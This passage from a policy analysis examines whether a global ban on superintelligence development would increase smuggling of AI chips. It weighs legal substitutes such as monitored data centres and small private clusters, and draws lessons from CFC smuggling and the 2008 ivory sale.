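The book suggests a lower limit than the treaty that accompanies it. A footnote in the draft treaty describes 16 H100-equivalents as twice the level the book mentions as clearly safe, so the book's figure is eight. Under that limit, a private owner could keep one server with eight H100s, or 53 H20s. At 40% utilisation, that hardware would take ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The same kinds of substitute would remain legal, and the Beijing professor's eight H200s would be exactly at the limit.

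A US bill from September 2026, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules in place. It would apply in the United States, but it would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

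On its own, that definition would leave far more hardware legal than MIRI's limits would, because it depends on the model rather than the number of chips. It could be stricter about existing models, since some might match human performance across a broad enough range of tasks to qualify. A global ban based on this definition would let a company own 100,000 H100s without putting them in a monitored facility, but could forbid the company from running the best models on them.

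## What would happen to black-market demand without legal substitutes

If legal chips keep buyers away from smugglers, a ban that takes those chips away should send the buyers back. In steps, the argument is:

1. Legal chips absorbed demand that would otherwise have gone to smugglers.
2. A global ban removes the legal chips.
3. The demand persists.
4. Black-market demand therefore rises.

A ban would change who buys on the black market. Chinese buyers can now generally use smuggled chips openly, but MIRI's draft agreement would make it an offence just to keep a large cluster outside a monitored facility. The black market would then serve people in any country who wanted such a cluster without inspectors.

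### The argument step by step

Legal chips reduced demand for smuggled ones only among some buyers. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent reportedly avoided smuggled chips anyway, but the drop in black-market sales in July 2025 suggests that other buyers saw the H20 as an alternative. The large companies could avoid smuggled chips because they have always had some alternative, whether H20s, Chinese chips or rented ones.

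A ban like the one MIRI proposes would leave monitored data centres and small private clusters as legal alternatives. These would help only if buyers could get the permitted computing power, and they might not. Few H200 chips had reached China almost a year after the US government agreed to sales. If inspectors were as slow to approve data centres, many buyers would be no better off than under a ban without exceptions.

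The assumption that demand would persist is the most doubtful. Companies train ever larger models partly because their rivals do and because they can sell the results. An effective ban would stop their rivals too, and nobody could openly sell an illegally trained model in a member country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. But a secret lead is worth more when everyone else has stopped, and the team warns that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others intervened. Commercial demand would probably shrink, but demand from a few governments or determined groups might grow.

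Even if all the demand persisted, black-market demand might not rise, because a ban would give some of the smugglers' current customers a legal way to get computing power. If the United States dropped its own restrictions, a small Chinese company that now buys smuggled B200s to run an open model could run it on the same kind of chip in a monitored data centre. Total demand for illegal chips would rise only if the buyers who lose their legal option want more computing power than those who gain one. But the total is a poor measure of danger, because a ban could halve the black market and still fail if one of the remaining customers used its chips to build superintelligence.

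### Who would still want unmonitored chips

People who run existing models would have the best legal alternative to smuggled chips, since they could use top-end chips in a monitored data centre. They also wouldn't fall behind by using an old model, because nobody else could legally train a better one.

Some of these users would still want privacy. A bank or a military laboratory might not trust foreign inspectors near its data, and a criminal would want to avoid any data centre that checks its customers. A private cluster of 16 H100s could meet modest needs, but organisations that need to serve many users privately would have to accept monitoring or break the law.

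People who train small models could do so freely, or with approval if the run is larger. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. This would suit a hospital that uses established methods to train a model to read scans. A start-up might find approval too slow and buy a few extra chips illegally. A researcher who wants to invent new training methods would be worse off, because the agreement restricts such research. But many such experiments need few chips, so the researcher could break the research rules on a legal cluster without buying smuggled chips.

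Companies and governments that want to train a frontier model would have no legal outlet. The largest run that inspectors could normally approve is a quarter of the size of the one behind DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025. To repeat that run in six months, at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, a developer would need:

4 × 10²⁴ / (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds) ≈ 640 H100s

That is 40 times the private limit, and it would only reproduce a model that others surpassed long ago. Passing the current frontier would probably take thousands of chips. So there would be few buyers left without a substitute, and their orders would be very large. Shops that sell a handful of chips at a time couldn't supply them, but sellers as large as Gate of the Era could. Large orders and large power bills are also easier for investigators to notice.

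### How much demand would go unserved

A simple calculation can show which of these uncertainties matter most:

black-market demand = total demand × share unserved × share of unserved buyers willing to break the law

The inputs below are assumptions, not estimates. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of computing power: 60 to run existing models, 10 to train small ones and 30 for frontier training. Suppose also that the ban leaves all of the frontier demand and three of the ten units for small models unmet. The table varies how well buyers who want to run existing models are served by monitored data centres.

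| Demand to run existing models that goes unserved | Total unserved (units) | Black-market demand if all are willing | If half are willing | If a quarter are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (monitored access works well) | 36 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 50% (access is slow, costly or distrusted) | 63 | 63 | 32 | 16 |
| 90% (no monitored access, only small clusters) | 87 | 87 | 44 | 22 |

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, or 33 units out of 100. If monitored access works well, more than nine in ten unserved buyers would have to be willing to break the law for black-market demand to exceed that level. Without monitored access, fewer than four in ten would be enough.

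The result also depends on the assumed mix of buyers. If frontier training made up 60 units and running existing models only 30, about 65 units would go unserved even with good access, and smuggling would match today's level of 33 units if half of those buyers turned to it. No published breakdown of Chinese demand shows which mix is more accurate. The calculation also ignores prices, and the 33 units measure what smugglers have delivered, which may be less than buyers wanted.

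### Illegal use and restricted supply

A ban would probably reduce the share of buyers willing to break the law, because buyers as well as smugglers would be committing an offence. The US government took this approach to smuggled refrigerants when the Environmental Protection Agency warned that customs officers could confiscate them even from people who had bought them from a reputable dealer. Any estimate of how much such a threat would deter buyers of AI chips is an assumption, but the threat would deter a government least.

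A ban might also restrict supply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips in only a couple of plants, and that existing chips wear out. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, smugglers would have to rely on old stock and theft. The economists Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, give a formula for the reverse case, in which legal sales draw buyers away from a black market. Adapted to a ban, it becomes approximately:

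extra illegal sales = extra illegal demand × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Here *s* is the percentage by which illegal supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which demand falls. Nobody has measured either for smuggled chips. *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) puts *s* at 0.4 for illegal ivory. With that figure and an assumed *d* of 1, only 29% of any extra demand would become extra sales, because higher prices would deter the rest. If a ban reduced *s* to 0.1, the share would fall to 9%.

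So a ban could increase demand for illegal chips and raise their price, but hardly change the number sold. The higher price would increase the reward for anyone who could divert chips from a monitored building. It would also favour the richest buyers, who are most able to pay for frontier training.

### What happened when governments banned CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, industrialised countries phased out CFCs first and developing countries had ten more years. The European Union ended most production in 1995 and the United States followed in 1996.

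A legal replacement for the most common refrigerant, CFC-12, was available and worked well in new equipment, but owners of older cars and refrigerators would have had to convert or replace their cooling systems to use it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* describes repair shops and refrigeration companies that bought smuggled CFC-12 instead. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) cites a US government report that put demand for CFC-12 in the late 1990s at 27 million pounds a year, 83% of it for vehicle air conditioning. The replacement therefore met demand only from people whose equipment could use it, much as the H20 met demand for generating text better than demand for training.

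Welch's law review article *HFC Smuggling* (2017) concludes that the cut in legal CFCs increased demand for illegal ones. However, the government report that Mahoney summarises estimates that smugglers brought 15 to 30 million pounds into the United States in 1994 and 1995, but only half as much in the next two years. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) gives 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes for the earlier period. This is evidently the same estimate, since 15 million pounds is 7,500 US tons.

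By these estimates, smuggling had already peaked before the 1996 ban, although The Christian Science Monitor writes that the black market "exploded" after it. The rise before the ban still fits the pressure-valve hypothesis, because heavy import taxes had made legal CFCs very expensive, and a legal substitute that few can afford does little to keep buyers from smugglers. Mahoney attributes the later fall to law enforcement. From 1998 to mid-2003, US courts convicted 119 people of smuggling ozone-depleting chemicals, including those who pleaded guilty.

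Europe's later phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming, more clearly supports the claim that cutting legal supply raises illegal demand. As the EU approached a 37% cut in supply in 2018, prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their original level and illegal trade surged, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports. When price and quantity rise together, demand for the illegal product has grown. The amount of illegal trade is uncertain, though, because the evidence comes from customs discrepancies, seizures and interviews with traders.

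### Recycled gas as a cover

The Montreal Protocol allowed trade in recycled CFCs so that owners of old equipment could keep using it. This absorbed some demand but also gave smugglers cover, because buyers can't easily tell new gas from recycled. In 1995 one company received a European licence to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, which still produced new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones.

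The profits were large. A German company called Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, a related group of chemicals, from China over three years. CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled gas. At those prices, 650 tonnes would have sold for about $21 million more than they cost. A court gave Taifun's director a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

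Smugglers also disguised CFCs by labelling them as the legal gases that were supposed to end demand for CFCs. This had become their main tactic in Europe by the late 1990s. The Dutch government banned all CFC imports, including recycled gas, from January 1995. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports that Dutch experts saw no other effective way to stop new CFCs from entering as recycled ones. The government gave up recycled imports, a legal substitute for smuggled gas, because they seemed to help smugglers more than they reduced demand for it.

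The same problem could be worse for chips under a global ban than under export controls, which make any H100 in China suspect. MIRI's drafts would let a private owner keep 16 H100s, and an illegal seventeenth would look the same as the legal ones. Inspectors would have to know how many chips an owner had and whether the chips worked together. But chips are easier to track than gas, because manufacturers can put a serial number on each one.

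CFCs are a poor guide to the supply of smuggled chips, because Chinese factories could legally make CFCs for years after the American ban. China's annual production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. A chip ban that included Taiwan, the United States and China would cover nearly all production from the start. Demand also differs, because CFC users needed a little gas for equipment that was gradually wearing out, whereas a frontier developer needs many chips at once and can use them for years. Smuggling could also do more harm under an AI ban, since a single successful training run could defeat the ban's purpose, while a small leak in the CFC ban did only a little damage to the ozone layer.

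### The 2008 ivory sale

The ivory trade tests the opposite case, in which governments added a legal supply to a market they had already banned. Countries banned international trade in ivory in 1989 under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. In July 2008 CITES approved China as a buyer, alongside Japan, in a one-time sale of stockpiled ivory from four African countries. China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. Supporters hoped that legal ivory would lower the price and give poachers less reason to kill elephants.

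Hsiang and Sekar used records of elephant carcasses from 77 sites in Africa and Asia between 2003 and 2013. They calculated the proportion of carcasses that showed signs of illegal killing at each site each year, then looked for a sudden change in 2008. They found that illegal ivory production rose abruptly by about 66%, and they used seizure data to estimate that smuggling out of Africa rose by 71%.

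Their explanation is that legal sales affect a black market in three ways. Legal ivory takes some buyers from illegal sellers, but it can also attract new buyers by making ivory more respectable, and it can help smugglers pass off illegal ivory as legal. Dealers in China, for example, reportedly kept the identity cards from legal carvings and used them to sell illegal ones. If the last two effects outweigh the first, legal sales enlarge the black market. By the same reasoning, removing a legal product could shrink the black market, the opposite of what the pressure-valve hypothesis predicts.

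CITES's technical advisers rejected the study in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They dated the rise in poaching to 2006, before the sale, and argued that the jump in 2008 disappears if sites with more carcasses are given more weight. They also suggested other causes, including the financial crisis and cheaper shipping. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, replied that the jump was 0.128 when they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses, compared with 0.129 in their original analysis. They added that shipping costs fell in 2009, a year too late, and that Chinese sales of gold, diamonds and jewellery showed no similar jump.

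Do, Levchenko and Ma made a more damaging criticism in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* They found the jump only at sites with few carcasses, while seven large sites accounted for more than half of the illegally killed elephants in the data. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one death can double the measured rate of poaching. When they reclassified seven carcasses at the smallest sites from illegal to legal deaths, out of nearly 1,000 found in 2008, the jump was no longer statistically significant. The result is fragile if so few errors could remove it, though this does not establish that anyone recorded the deaths wrongly.

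Do and colleagues also found no marked change in ivory prices in 2008. This is weaker evidence against the study, because new demand would raise prices and easier smuggling would lower them, so the two effects could cancel out. Later research complicates the timing, as *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa* dates the wave of poaching from around 2007. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty* links poaching to poverty, corruption and ivory prices.

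The claim that the sale caused more poaching is therefore unproven, but the sale also did not bring the lasting fall that its supporters expected. The advisers' own figures show only a temporary dip in 2009, the year the ivory arrived, before poaching climbed to a peak in 2011. Legal supply may have displaced too little illegal ivory for the effect to be detectable against the rising trend.

Ivory differs enough from chips that the study is a weak guide to a chip ban. Ivory buyers care about status and fashion, so a legal sale could make ownership more acceptable. Companies buy chips for computing, and there is no sign that legal H20s made smuggled H100s more acceptable. An H20 is also a different product from an H100, so a smuggled H100 is harder to pass off as legal than an illegal tusk is. Illegal chips would be easier to pass off as legal under a ban that allowed small private holdings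 of a chip but prohibited large ones.

### Which legal outlets to leave open

A government designing a ban has to decide which uses to permit. Each permitted use absorbs some of the demand for smuggled chips, but it may also leave computing power that inspectors can't see. Scher and colleagues stress that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of all chips. A permitted use that draws many buyers away from smugglers can still do more harm than good if it leaves enough unmonitored chips for a frontier training run.

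| Legal outlet | Demand it could absorb | Unmonitored computing power it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models in monitored data centres | Most demand to run models | None, if inspection works |
| Private clusters of up to 16 H100s | Universities, small companies, users who need privacy | 160,000 H100-equivalents if 10,000 owners use the full allowance |
| Large private clusters of chips for inference only | Companies that serve many users and refuse monitoring | 15,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic for every 100,000 chips like the H20 |

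Monitored access meets the most demand while providing the least unmonitored computing power. It could also persuade countries to join, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering it as an incentive. But someone might train a prohibited model inside an approved building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. However, that result was obtained with cooperating operators, and no one has systematically tested the method against deliberate evasion. Even at 95% accuracy, the software would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, so inspectors would also need other checks.

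If stricter checks are slow or expose customers' data, some users will prefer an illegal private cluster. Inspectors could reduce this problem by measuring how the chips are working without reading what users type. A modest risk of missing a small violation may be worth accepting if it keeps thousands of ordinary customers in buildings where a large violation would be visible.

Permitted small clusters mainly serve people who would otherwise have the best excuse for breaking the rules, such as university researchers and companies with confidential data. They absorb much less demand than monitored data centres could. Ten thousand clusters at the 16-chip limit would contain about as much computing power as smugglers brought into China in 2024, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Spread among separate owners, these chips couldn't train a frontier model, but they could supply a black market. A buyer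 who wanted 640 H100s would need to buy all the chips of 40 owners, or of 80 if the limit were eight.

Governments could make that harder by registering each sale, so that there is a record when a cluster changes hands. Owners would lose some privacy but could still use their chips without supervision. Registration would also make it less likely that smugglers could pass off their chips as legal holdings, as CFC smugglers passed off new gas as recycled. Abolishing the allowance would remove this cover, but it would make every university with a few chips a potential customer for smugglers, and small holdings are the hardest to find.

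Chips restricted to inference are the closest equivalent to the near-threshold chips that Nvidia sold to China. A ban could let companies own large numbers of them on the grounds that they are bad at training. But the H20 shows that a chip's design alone is a weak safeguard. About 2,900 to 4,300 H20s, running at 40 to 60% of their theoretical speed, could repeat R1's training in six months, and Chinese companies bought a million in 2024. A private allowance large enough to satisfy a big cloud company would therefore be large enough for prohibited training.

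A slower interconnect would make such training less practical, and a lock built into the chip could in principle prevent it. One proposal would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. But according to Ansari, no working prototypes of such on-chip controls exist. Development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread adoption would take another four years. Nvidia's chips already have counters that can measure how much work the chips do, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

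Even a reliable lock would not fully separate running models from training them. Training now involves running models, so an inference-only chip could still do some of the work. Until locks exist and inspectors can check them, inference-only chips would be safer inside monitored data centres, where their fast memory would still make them useful. They could lower the cost of legal access there, which is one of the few ways to compete with smugglers without leaving more computing power unmonitored.
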